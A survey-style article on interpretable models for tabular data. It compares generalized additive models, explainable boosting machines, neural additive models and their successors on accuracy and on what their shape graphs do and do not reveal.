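# Interpretable neural networks for tabular data: neural additive models and sparse feature masks compared with explanations of tree ensembles

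## Tabular data, additive models and boosted trees

Interpretable neural networks for tabular data have a restricted structure, which is meant to let a person see how the network arrives at a prediction. Tabular data have one row per case and one column per attribute, or feature, as in a spreadsheet. A hospital's table might have a row for each patient, columns for age, temperature and asthma, and a final column, the label, for whether the patient died. A model learns from rows with known labels and then predicts the labels of new rows. Unlike the pixels of a photograph, the columns usually mean something on their own, so it makes sense to ask how a model used each one.

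Interpretable neural networks for tabular data have two main designs. A neural additive model (NAM) learns one curve per feature and adds up the curves' values. TabNet and its relatives compute a new set of weights over the features for every row, many of them zero, and multiply the features by those weights before processing them. Both designs are compared with older methods. Generalized additive models, which come from 1980s statistics, have a reputation for being easy to interpret. Gradient-boosted trees have long been a standard choice for accuracy on tabular data, and users inspect them through importance scores and SHAP, which divides a prediction into shares for the features.

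### The generalized additive model

Linear regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the products. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, put a freely shaped curve in place of each product. The resulting model, a GAM or simply an additive model, has the form

g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fK(xK)

Here x1 to xK are the K features of a row, b is a constant, and each f is a shape function, a curve that gives one feature's contribution at each of its values. E[y] is the expected label, which for a yes-or-no label is the probability of a yes. The link function g relates E[y] to the sum. A sum of curves can be any number, but a probability p must stay between 0 and 1, so classifiers normally use the logit, log(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the odds. Hastie and Tibshirani give another reason to use the logit in medicine, which is that a population's base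 rate enters only as an additive constant, leaving the curves to describe what raises or lowers that rate.

A total score s converts to a probability as 1/(1 + exp(−s)). Suppose a feature contributes +1. In a row where everything else sums to 0, the probability rises from 50% to 73%, an increase of 23 percentage points. In a row where everything else sums to −3.9, it rises from 2% to about 5%, an increase of three points. The odds grow by the same factor of 2.7 in both rows, from 1:1 to 2.7:1 and from 1:49 to 1:18. A shape function gives the same contribution at the same feature value in every row, but the change in probability also depends on the rest of the score, so the height of the curve doesn't measure that change.

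The data contain only the label, not each feature's separate contribution, so Hastie and Tibshirani fitted the curves by backfitting, a procedure they credit to work by Friedman and Stuetzle in 1981. For a numerical label, backfitting starts with the constant set to the average label and every curve set to zero. It takes the first feature and subtracts the constant and the current values of all the other curves from each label, which leaves the partial residual. A smooth line through the partial residuals, plotted against the first feature, becomes that feature's new curve. The procedure does the same for each remaining feature, then repeats the cycle until the squared error stops falling. For yes-or-no labels, an outer loop first converts the labels into a working response on the logit scale, and backfitting runs on that.

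The 1986 smoother fitted a straight line to the points nearest each value, and splines (smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces) were only an option. Hastie and Tibshirani's follow-up report, *Generalized Additive Models, Cubic Splines and Penalized Likelihood*, put cubic splines into the algorithm, and splines became the traditional choice.

Additive models sum a separate curve for each feature because a single surface over all the features is hard to learn. Smoothing works by averaging over neighbours, and with many features a row has hardly any near neighbours. Fitting one curve at a time avoids this problem but introduces bias wherever features act jointly. The 1986 paper also warns of a problem that matters for later models. The best-fitting sum is unique, but the individual curves may not be, because features that depend on one another can allow the same sum to be written in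 more than one way.

### From boosted trees back to an additive model

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a row, each of the form "is this feature at least t?", and the results lead to a leaf that holds a score. One small tree is easy to follow but usually crude. Gradient boosting combines many trees. Friedman (2001) developed the method for trees in *Greedy function approximation*. The algorithm starts from a constant prediction, measures the errors, fits a small tree to them, adds a fraction of that tree's scores to the prediction, and repeats. XGBoost, the implementation that Chen and Guestrin presented in *XGBoost* (2016), adds a penalty on complexity. *What Functions Does XGBoost Learn?* (2026) describes the finished model as a finite sum of trees of limited depth.

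A boosted ensemble is already a sum of trees, but each tree can combine several features. A tree that splits first on age and then on temperature gives a score that depends on both, and with a thousand such trees nobody can tell what age contributes on its own. If each tree uses only one feature, however, the trees that use age add up to a single step-shaped curve, and the ensemble is a generalized additive model (GAM).

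The explainable boosting machine (EBM) uses this restriction. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (Nori, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) describes its training algorithm. The algorithm first sorts each feature's values into bins with roughly equal numbers of rows. It grows a shallow tree on the first feature alone, multiplies the tree's output in each bin by a small learning rate, and stores the result in a table as the initial estimate of that feature's shape function. It then fits a tree on the second feature alone to the remaining errors, and continues through the other features in the same way. The algorithm repeats this cycle, for 300 rounds in the paper's experiments, and adds each new tree's values to the table for its feature. The final model has one lookup table per feature. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), who introduced the first implementation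 in *InterpretML*, explain that the very low learning rate keeps the order of the features from mattering, and that cycling through the features reduces the effect of correlated features.

The current software departs from this description. According to the documentation for InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, releases since February 2024 mix greedy steps with the cyclic ones at a ratio of ten to one by default. The defaults also include pairwise terms, which are functions of two features that capture their interaction. The number of these terms is 0.9 times the number of features. According to the same documentation, greedy steps and a new smoothing stage may change the learned curves. Two analysts who fit an EBM to the same table can therefore get differently shaped graphs because they installed different versions.

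### Asthma and pneumonia

The standard argument for being able to read such graphs comes from a medical project of the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts how researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, an additive model whose curves are straight lines. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.) The researchers nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on patients.

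The reason was that another, less accurate program had learned from the same kind of data that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to Caruana's later talk summary, published by AAAS as *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team showed this rule to the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide on admissions would have sent asthmatics home, even though hospital care was the reason for their lower death rate. The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma error from a neural network, but they could not find out what similar errors it contained.

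Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M, an additive model with pairwise terms, on 14,199 of these patients and 46 features. It reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but this time an expert could delete or redraw its graph without changing the other terms. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. An odd flat stretch in the heart-rate graph led them to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had coded every normal rate as zero.

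The case shows that a model can be accurate on unseen patients and still be dangerous to use, and that reading the model can expose the danger. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed it, since the asthma pattern holds among them too. The case does not show that a readable model explains how the world works. The asthma graph accurately represented what the model had learned but was misleading about asthma itself, and it took doctors who knew where those patients were sent for care to see the difference. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs rest on correlation, and that some would change if a correlated feature were added or dropped and the model retrained. The 2015 result was also hardly a blind test, since the team knew about the asthma pattern in advance, and its suspicions about chest pain and lung disease were not confirmed.

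Whether the graph needs correcting depends on how the model is used. In the slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the unedited model correct for actuarial purposes. An insurer wants to know who dies under the care that patients actually get, which is not what a doctor needs to know when deciding on that care.

### What "interpretable" means

An additive model is intrinsically interpretable, meaning that people can read its computation directly. A post-hoc explanation instead comes from a separate procedure applied to a trained model. SHAP and LIME are two such procedures. LIME fits a small linear model to a black box's behaviour around a single row.

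Beyond that division, the meaning of "interpretable" varies between papers. Friedman (2001) calls boosted trees interpretable in his abstract, while Caruana and colleagues list them among the unintelligible models. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that people were using one word for several properties, and distinguished three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation from the inputs and parameters in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether one can prove that it will converge to a unique solution.

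The pneumonia model has 56 terms, so a person with enough patience could look up 56 values and add them. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms. Each of its graphs is as easy to read as those of the pneumonia model, but nobody can keep the whole model in mind, so it is decomposable but not simulatable. The researchers presented it through the six largest contributions for each of three patients. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable, and that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Decomposability is also limited because a term's weight can depend on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the table also records old age, infancy and immune deficiency.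 *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its models by Lipton's three senses of transparency and treats shape functions as a matter of decomposability.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should not rely on post-hoc explanations. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be an equivalent model, making the black box unnecessary. Any real explanation is therefore wrong for some inputs, and the user does not know which. An explanation can also match the predictions while using different features. Age and criminal history correlate with race in American arrest data, so a rule that uses race can imitate a risk score that never takes race as an input. Rudin also disputes the common defence that black boxes predict better, arguing that the difference is often negligible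 for tables with meaningful columns. A list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted re-arrest in Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well.

The main objection to preferring interpretable models concerns cases where they perform worse. Lipton warns that demanding transparency can reduce predictive power, and that winning doctors' trust with a simple model may work against the larger aim of better health care. In the pneumonia project, for example, a fall in AUC from 0.86 to 0.77 means that many more patients are ranked in the wrong order. Rudin's rule as worded avoids the objection because it applies only when performance is equal, but its relevance then depends on how often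 that happens. The evidence on EBMs is mixed. In the 2019 InterpretML comparison, the EBM came first or tied for first on four of five datasets, though every model used its default settings and two of the datasets had under 600 rows. In the 2021 experiments, LightGBM, another boosted-tree package, beat EBMs more than half the time when both ran without privacy protection. Rudin also concedes that good interpretable models take expertise and computation that many organisations lack.

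*Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) claims that an additive network has the "inherent intelligibility" of a GAM, and that its plotted curves describe exactly how it computes a prediction. These claims hold only if the plots contain the whole computation, GAMs are as intelligible as they are reputed to be, and the network's curves are at least as stable as those fitted with splines or boosted trees. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) urges caution because very different curves can predict equally well.

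The other claim, made for TabNet and related networks, is that a sparse mask shows which features the network used. The mask is the set of weights the network puts on the features of one row. The claim holds only if a weight of zero keeps a feature out of the prediction and a weight above zero means the feature affected the prediction.

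## Neural additive models

In a neural additive model, each shape function is a small neural network with a single feature as its input.

The idea is older than deep learning. *Generalized Additive Neural Networks* (Potts, 1999) restricted a network to learning a sum of one-feature functions. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the procedure began with a single hidden unit per feature. (A hidden unit multiplies its input by a weight, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation.) A person then inspected plots of the partial residuals, judged which features needed a more flexible curve, added or removed units, and retrained the network. This was so laborious that the networks usually stayed at about one hidden unit per feature. Others later replaced the person's judgement with an automatic search, but tree-based additive models had become more accurate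 by the time Agarwal and colleagues returned to the idea in 2020.

### How a NAM is built and trained

The plainer version of Agarwal and colleagues' NAM gives each feature its own network with three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, or 6,401 parameters per feature. To score a row, the model runs each value through its feature's network, adds up the outputs and a single bias term, and applies the link function.

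All the subnetworks train at once by backpropagation, which calculates how the prediction error would change with each weight and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. For a yes-or-no label y, coded 1 or 0, and a predicted probability p, the derivative of the usual classification loss with respect to each subnetwork's output is p − y. Every subnetwork therefore gets the same correction for a given row, but applies it at its own feature's value. Backfitting and EBMs instead update one curve at a time on what the others have left unexplained. If two features always move together, their subnetworks receive matching corrections, and how their combined effect is divided between them depends on the starting weights and the penalties used in training.

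After training, Agarwal and colleagues centre each curve by subtracting its average over the training rows and adding that average to the bias. Otherwise, one could add 2 to the age curve, subtract 2 from the temperature curve and get the same predictions from different graphs. Centring removes this ambiguity, but not the ambiguity caused by correlated features. It also means that a positive value on a curve raises the score above the average and a negative value lowers it. Agarwal and colleagues also say that one can then delete a curve without biasing the predictions. This is true for numerical labels, but for a classifier it is true only on the logit scale. The average probability can still change, because the conversion from logits to probabilities is not linear.

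Agarwal and colleagues train an ensemble of up to a hundred NAMs that start from different random weights, and draw each member's curve as a thin blue line. Pink bars behind the lines show how many rows have each value. Where the lines spread apart, the members have learned different effects, usually over a range with few rows. The ensemble predicts with the average of its members. If the averaging happens before the link function, the mean curves describe the ensemble exactly, because an average of additive scores is also additive.

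### Jumps and the ExU unit

Real tables contain abrupt jumps. In MIMIC-II, a dataset of intensive-care patients, the predicted risk of death drops suddenly at a PF ratio of 332. The PF ratio measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Most patients never had it measured, and whoever prepared the table filled the gaps with the mean, 332. Since doctors often skip the test for patients who seem well, the risk at that value falls to the level of healthy patients.

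Ordinary networks tend to smooth over such a jump. Their standard activation, ReLU, turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones alone, so a ReLU unit's output is flat up to some value of the feature and then rises in a straight line without end. Two ReLU units can make a jump if the first rises very steeply and the second cancels it a short distance later. Their weights must then be large and match closely, or the error spreads over everything to the right of the jump. Training that starts from small weights and takes small steps finds gentle curves first. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this known bias towards smooth functions might explain the failure. They also note that the failure disappeared when each training step used the whole dataset instead of a small batch.

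They demonstrated this on a toy dataset of 100 evenly spaced inputs between −1 and 1. Each input has its own random probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and 100 yes-or-no labels drawn with that probability. A network with 1,024 ReLU units, trained for 10,000 passes over the data, learned a fairly smooth line through the scatter, as did a deeper ReLU network.

Their remedy is the exp-centred, or ExU, unit:

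h(x) = f(e^w · (x − b))

Here b sets the position along the feature's axis, e^w is the slope and f is the activation. Training can change steep slopes easily because it adjusts w rather than the slope itself. Raising w by 0.1 makes any slope about 10% steeper, whereas an ordinary weight of 50 would have to change by 5 to do the same. The paper uses a ReLU capped at 1 for f, so the unit is zero up to b, rises to 1 over a distance of e^(−w) and stays there, forming a slightly blurred step. The paper starts w at around 3 to 4, so the steps are initially about 0.02 to 0.05 wide, and neighbouring points in the toy data are 0.02 apart. A weighted sum of a thousand such steps looks much like the step function that boosted trees produce for an EBM. The network with these units fit the toy data closely.

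The probabilities in the toy data are random, so there is nothing to generalise, and Agarwal and colleagues say the dataset tests the ability to overfit. Overfitting is a danger on real data, so ExU networks need strong regularization, which discourages the model from fitting noise. Dropout switches off random hidden units at each training step, and weight decay penalises large weights. An output penalty on the squared output of every subnetwork keeps a feature's contribution near zero unless a larger one improves the fit enough. Feature dropout switches off whole subnetworks to spread credit across correlated features. The tuned settings in the paper's appendix put feature dropout at zero for all four datasets in the published accuracy table, so those models were trained without the only one of these methods aimed at correlated features.

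The original experiments gave only weak support for ExU units, and later work has weakened the case further. Tuning chose ReLU subnetworks for two of the four datasets and ExU for the other two, MIMIC-II and credit-card fraud. Both kinds reached an AUC of about 0.829 on MIMIC-II. ExU clearly helped only on credit-card fraud, where it reached 0.980 against 0.974 for ReLU, but almost all the features in that dataset are anonymised mixtures of the original variables, so nobody can interpret their curves. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, tried both kinds on a wider range of data and report that the three-layer ReLU version was the best NAM in most experiments. They mention this in passing while counting parameters, rather than as the result of a direct comparison.

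Kim, Choi and Kim (2022), in *Higher-order Neural Additive Models*, go further and argue that ExU units often fail to learn from negative inputs. Their proof leaves out b, and without b the unit outputs zero for every negative x, so its gradient there is also zero. Real ExU units include b, and a unit whose b starts below the data avoids the problem, so the failure depends on starting values. Their replacement unit, whose slope can also be negative, raised the share of variance explained on California house prices from 0.782 to 0.797, with standard deviations of about 0.01 for both. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) still uses ExU units where a curve has local detail, but replaces the capped ReLU with smooth activations.

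### Is the loss of accuracy small?

Agarwal and colleagues claim that NAMs suffer "little loss in prediction accuracy" on tabular data. Their published test used four datasets and five-fold cross-validation, which splits the rows into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. For each part, they averaged 20 NAMs, 20 unrestricted networks or 100 EBMs, trained on different random subsets of the remaining rows. For the two regression datasets, they measured root-mean-square error (RMSE), where lower is better.

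| Model | MIMIC-II deaths (AUC) | Credit fraud (AUC) | California house prices (RMSE) | FICO credit scores (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Single decision tree | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.720 | 4.900 |
| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Unrestricted network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

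The paper describes its AUC as the area under the precision-recall curve, a stricter measure when positives are rare, but the reported values fit the area under the ROC curve. On the same fraud data, Kim and colleagues measured a ROC AUC of 0.978 for logistic regression and a precision-recall AUC of 0.800.

The claim that NAMs lose little accuracy holds on MIMIC-II, where the NAM scores within 0.002 of the unrestricted network and 0.014 of XGBoost, and scores vary by 0.006 to 0.009 between folds. It also holds on credit fraud, but logistic regression already scores 0.975 there, so there is hardly any accuracy to lose. On the credit scores, the NAM's error is 5% larger than the unrestricted network's, which may or may not count as a small loss.

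On California house prices, the NAM's error is 14% larger than the unrestricted network's, or about $56,000 against $49,000 per district at 1990 prices. This is likely because the table gives latitude and longitude as separate columns, and a sum of a latitude curve and a longitude curve can't raise the predicted price in San Francisco without also raising it along the city's whole parallel and meridian. Pairwise terms, which model two features jointly, are meant for such cases.

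The XGBoost baseline also seems to have been weak. When Radenovic and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own split and tuning, the NAM scored 0.572, close to the original figure, but XGBoost improved to 0.443, so the NAM's error was 29% larger than XGBoost's.

Results on other datasets were both better and much worse. On CoverType, which involves predicting the dominant tree species in a patch of forest, Radenovic and colleagues found that a NAM was right 74% of the time, XGBoost 89% and an unrestricted network 97%. On hourly bicycle rentals, Kim and colleagues found that a NAM explained 69% of the variance and XGBoost 95%. Working days have rush hours that weekends lack, but an additive model has to use the same hourly curve for both. In the same study, the NAM beat XGBoost at predicting loan repayment and also deaths in MIMIC-III, a later intensive-care dataset, where its AUC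 was 0.815 against 0.791. How much accuracy an additive model loses depends on how strongly the features interact, and measuring the loss requires training an unrestricted model on the same data for comparison.

These figures give little reason to prefer a NAM to an EBM for accuracy. In the original table, the EBM does slightly better on two datasets and slightly worse on two. The published paper therefore bases its case for NAMs on things that networks can do and boosted trees can't easily do.

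### Several tasks, COMPAS and treatment effects

NAMs can be used for multitask learning, in which a single model predicts several labels. In a multitask NAM, each feature has several subnetworks, and each task uses its own weighted combination of their outputs. Tasks can therefore share a curve, while each task still has one readable curve per feature. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with six tasks built from a shared set of functions, including a fast sine and a fast cosine of the same feature, plus noise. In a typical run, a NAM trained on one task alone recovered the wavy curve poorly, whereas the multitask NAM recovered the curves of all the tasks. Giving the single-task NAM as many subnetworks helped only slightly, so the gain came from pooling the data. However, these tasks were designed to share curves, and real tasks may not.

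The researchers also ran a multitask NAM on the COMPAS recidivism data from Broward County, but an earlier single-task experiment on those data, in the 2020 preprint, is more instructive for interpretability. In that experiment, NAMs reached an average AUC of 0.741 over the five folds, against 0.742 for XGBoost and 0.730 for logistic regression. The curve for race showed a higher predicted risk of reoffending for black defendants than for white or Asian ones. Agarwal and colleagues recommend keeping race as a feature during training and setting its curve to zero afterwards. They argue that if race is removed before training, correlated features will take over its effect and the bias will be harder to find.

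Zeroing the curve for race after training is sensible, but it removes only the direct contribution of race. Correlated features keep whatever part of the effect they picked up in training. Kim and colleagues tried the edit on a related model with interactions between features. The AUC fell from 0.832 to 0.817, while their measure of disparate impact for African American defendants improved from 0.35 to 0.52, where 1 conventionally means equal rates of favourable outcomes.

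A third experiment trained NAMs as part of a larger model, which is possible because NAMs are differentiable. From data on over 3,000 Covid-19 patients, Agarwal and colleagues built a model whose predicted mortality risk combines the patient's risk without treatment with a benefit for each treatment received. NAMs computed these benefits from the patient's age, laboratory results and other features. In the graphs, for example, the "expected benefit" of anti-coagulants shrinks as a marker of inflammation rises. These benefits may not be the treatments' actual effects, because the model learned from recorded treatments and deaths, and doctors choose treatments according to how ill a patient is. The asthma case had the same problem, and making the curves readable doesn't remove it.

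### Later designs

A NAM needs a separate network for every feature, which becomes expensive for wide tables. The neural basis model (NBM) of Radenovic and colleagues has one network for all features. It takes a single number and returns the values of B basis functions h1 to hB, where B is normally 100. Each feature's curve is a weighted sum of them:

fi(x) = ai1·h1(x) + ai2·h2(x) + ... + aiB·hB(x)

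Only the weights a are specific to each feature. The model is still additive across features, so the curves can be plotted as for a NAM. With ten features, the two designs have about the same number of parameters, while on text and image data the NBM has 10 to 50 times fewer. A proof in the appendix to *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* indicates that the number of basis functions need grow only with the logarithm of the number of features. The proof assumes that the true curves come from a well-behaved family of functions, and it is not known whether arbitrary neural networks meet its conditions.

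NBMs were slightly more accurate than NAMs on every dataset where Radenovic and colleagues ran both, and their graphs were more consistent. When the researchers trained 100 models of each kind on the California data, changing only the random seed, the average standard deviation of the curves was 0.99 for NAMs and 0.20 for NBMs. Most of the difference arose where data were scarce. This consistency is useful to anyone who needs reproducible graphs, but it is weaker as evidence that the graphs are right. In a nearly empty region, the NBM curves are similar because of the shared basis functions, and there are few rows to check them against. If readers use the spread of an ensemble as a measure of confidence, as Agarwal and colleagues propose, an NBM will appear more certain there even though it has no more data than a NAM.

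NODE-GAM, which Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg introduced in 2022, uses trees but trains them by gradient descent, like a network. It builds on neural oblivious decision ensembles (NODE), whose trees apply the same test at every node of a given depth. Gradient training cannot handle a hard choice of which feature to test, so each tree starts by testing a weighted blend of features. A setting called the temperature then falls gradually during training, a process known as annealing, until nearly all the weight rests on one feature. Annealing makes the model readable, because a tree that tests a blend of two features depends on both. The sum of trees becomes an additive model only when each tree's weights have settled on a single feature. In the comparison by Radenovic and colleagues, who copied NODE-GAM's scores from its own paper, it beat NAMs on five of eight datasets and lost on three, mostly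 by tiny margins.

The Gaussian-process version, GP-NAM, simplifies the subnetwork instead. Each curve is a weighted sum of cosine waves with fixed, randomly chosen frequencies. This sum approximates a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model of smooth curves. Training adjusts only the weights, which is a convex problem for the usual losses, so it cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. With a suitable penalty the solution is also unique, so two runs with the same waves produce the same curves, whatever the starting weights.

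*Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues, 2024) presents a design for tables with hundreds or thousands of columns. The model has a fixed number of curves, 50 or 500, and learns during training which feature each curve uses. As in NODE-GAM, every curve starts from a weighted blend of all features. The weights come from entmax, a function that can set some of them exactly to zero, and its temperature falls from 1 to 0.01 over the first 4,000 training steps. The model then keeps only the highest-weighted feature for each curve.

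On six datasets with 561 to 5,000 features, 500 selected curves did about as well as a full NAM. On guillermo, which has 4,296 features, they did slightly better, with 78.0% accuracy against 77.1%, while XGBoost reached 82.0%. With only 50 curves, accuracy fell on all six datasets, for example from 95.3% to 92.6% in recognising spoken letters. Choosing the features during training was still far better than picking the 50 most informative ones beforehand, which gave 74.7% on the letters, though picking them beforehand worked better on guillermo. On two of the six datasets, plain logistic regression beat every other model in the study. Kishimoto and colleagues say their method does not compromise interpretability. This is true of a single curve, but a reader who wants the accuracy of the full model still has to read 500 graphs. The formula also allows two curves to choose the same feature,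 and the reader then has to add them before interpreting them.

### What an "exact description" covers

Agarwal and colleagues write that a NAM's graphs are "not just an explanation but an *exact* description" of how the model computes a prediction. The published paper concludes that a decision-maker who reads the graphs can easily interpret the model and understand exactly how it makes decisions. This conclusion rests on the premises that the graphs describe the computation exactly and that each feature can be read without looking at the others.

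The first premise is true, and it is an advantage over SHAP or LIME. Anyone with the graphs, the bias and the link function can reproduce every prediction as precisely as they can read the curves. In one of the paper's examples, an applicant for credit has an average of 235 months on file and uses none of the available credit limit. A reader can look up these values and those of the other features on their graphs, then add the resulting numbers to get the predicted FICO score. Nothing else contributes to the prediction, so the objection that an explanation may differ from the model doesn't apply.

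The graphs show how much each feature adds to the model's output. For a classifier, that output is on the logit scale, so the graph for age doesn't give the change in anyone's probability of dying. The model also relies on the values recorded in the table. At a PF ratio of 332, the graph correctly shows a low contribution, but it can't show that most patients recorded with that value were never measured. The few who really had a ratio of 332 get the same low contribution. Agarwal and colleagues worked this out by going back to the data.

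The graphs also don't show what would happen if somebody intervened. In its discussion of MIMIC-II, the paper says that NAMs are not causal models and that the plots reveal neither why the model learned a pattern nor what lowering a patient's fever would do. Yet a few pages later, it interprets the curve for the share of the credit limit in use to mean that using some credit raises your score and using too much is bad. That is advice about what to do, but the curve was fitted by comparing different people. Loan officers are likely to read the curve causally too, since the designers of NAMs did.

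The second premise holds for the arithmetic in the strict sense that fi(xi) has the same value whatever values the other features take. But the curve for a laboratory value, and what it means, depends on which other columns the table has, as the weight on vaccination does in Lipton's flu example. The premise therefore doesn't justify reading the curve for bilirubin as "the effect of bilirubin".

Exactness alone does not make a model interpretable. The weights of an ordinary deep network also describe exactly how it computes a prediction, but nobody understands the network by reading them. NAM graphs are easier to understand because they are few, two-dimensional and familiar, though how far this holds depends on the dataset. MIMIC-II has 17 features, so its graphs fit on a page. Radenovic and colleagues trained an NBM on news articles with 146,016 features, one for each word in the vocabulary.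 Its curves describe the model just as exactly, but there are too many for anyone to look at most of them.

The paper's evidence that people can understand the 17 graphs is that its authors went through them with medical advice. They found most of the curves consistent with medical knowledge. Doctors thought it was probably correct that patients with AIDS had a lower risk of dying in intensive care, since those patients had not come in with something more dangerous. The authors left other details unexplained, such as a dip in risk at a bilirubin level near 35 and a small rise at ages 18 and 19. They suggest that risk jumps at blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225 because doctors start stronger treatments at those levels. This is plausible, but NAMs with ordinary ReLU units produced smoother graphs from the same patients and predicted deaths equally well. Each set of graphs describes its own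 model exactly, and the accuracy figures give no reason to believe the jagged set over the smooth one.

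## Pairwise terms, accuracy and readability

An additive model cannot represent exclusive-or (XOR), the function of two binary features that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. In any sum b + f1(x1) + f2(x2), the scores for the rows (0,0) and (1,1) have the same total as the scores for (0,1) and (1,0), because both totals contain the constant twice and each curve value once. For XOR, the first total is 0 and the second is 2. A link function doesn't help, because a classifier would need negative scores for the first two rows and positive scores for the other two, so the totals would still differ. If the four combinations are equally common, the best additive model has two flat curves and predicts 0.5 everywhere. Someone reading those curves would conclude that neither feature matters, although together they determine the label.

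*The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) turns this check into a general test, which swaps two rows' values for one feature and compares the sum of the model's outputs before and after the swap. Di Cecco proves that a function is additive if and only if the two sums are equal for every pair of rows and every feature. The function x1 AND x2, which is 1 only at (1,1), also fails the test. An additive classifier can still get every AND row right, because the score x1 + x2 − 1.5 is positive only at (1,1). Whether two features interact therefore depends on the scale on which the model adds their effects. For example, the product of two positive features is an interaction, but the logarithm of that product is the sum of the features' logarithms.

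The usual remedy is the GA2M, which Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*. Its pairwise terms form a second sum:

g(E[y]) = b + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

The second sum runs over a chosen set of feature pairs. A heatmap can show each pairwise term, with one feature on each axis and colour for the contribution. A table with K features has K(K−1)/2 possible pairs, so 20 features give 190 heatmaps on top of the 20 curves, and 100 features give 4,950. Few people would read 190 heatmaps, and fitting thousands of surfaces is slow and makes overfitting more likely. The designer of a GA2M therefore has to decide which pairs to include.

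### Choosing the pairs

Lou and colleagues fit the single-feature curves first, then look for pairs of features that help predict the remaining errors. Their ranking method, FAST, cuts each of the two features once, which divides the rows into four quadrants, and predicts the average remaining error in each quadrant. It tries every combination of cuts and scores the pair by the smallest squared error it finds. XOR is an easy case because the flat single-feature curves leave errors of +0.5 and −0.5, which one cut per feature separates completely.

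FAST is quick because it sorts each feature into a few bins and keeps running totals, so it needs only one pass over the data per pair. On a synthetic problem with 10,000 rows, ten features and 11 truly interacting pairs, it ranked ten of the 11 at the top. The whole procedure took about ten seconds, mostly for the additive model. Grove, a more accurate method that retrains a model with each interaction forbidden in turn, took almost a week. FAST does less well when there are many pairs and few rows. With 100 features and 1,000 interactions, it needed about a million rows to reach an average precision above 0.7.

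Correlated features cause another problem because FAST examines each pair in isolation. If x1 interacts with x2 and x6 is nearly a copy of x1, then x6 and x2 also seem to interact. Lou and colleagues tested this with a correlation of 0.95. FAST proposed the false pair, but the pair's weight shrank quickly once the model fitted all the chosen pairs together. They conclude that a few false pairs do little harm, but this test used only one synthetic function, and the true pair was also among the candidates.

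GAMI-Net (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2020) is a neural GA2M with further restrictions built into its training. It gives each curve and surface its own small network and trains in three stages. The first stage trains only the curves, ranks them by how much their values vary over the training rows, and keeps the fewest top-ranked curves that bring validation loss within 1% of the best. The second ranks pairs of features with a method from Lou and colleagues, trains surfaces for at most 20 of them on the remaining errors, and prunes those surfaces in the same way. The third retrains the curves and surfaces that were kept.

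Under a rule statisticians call weak heredity, a pair can enter GAMI-Net only if at least one of its features kept its own curve. The rule shortens the search, and Yang and colleagues support it by citing a review of published factorial experiments. But it can exclude an XOR interaction, where neither feature has an effect alone and both curves are likely to be pruned. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy when they dropped the rule, so such pairs may be rare in practice, but an analyst who suspects one should turn the rule off.

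In a simulation with 100 features, only six of which mattered, GAMI-Net kept exactly the six correct curves and two correct pairs. An EBM kept all 100 curves and 20 pairs, and the true effects accounted for only about 80% of the variation in its terms. On hourly bicycle rentals, GAMI-Net kept nine of 12 curves and the maximum of 20 pairs, so the limit may have excluded other useful pairs. Across 20 more regression datasets, neither GAMI-Net nor the EBM was consistently more accurate.

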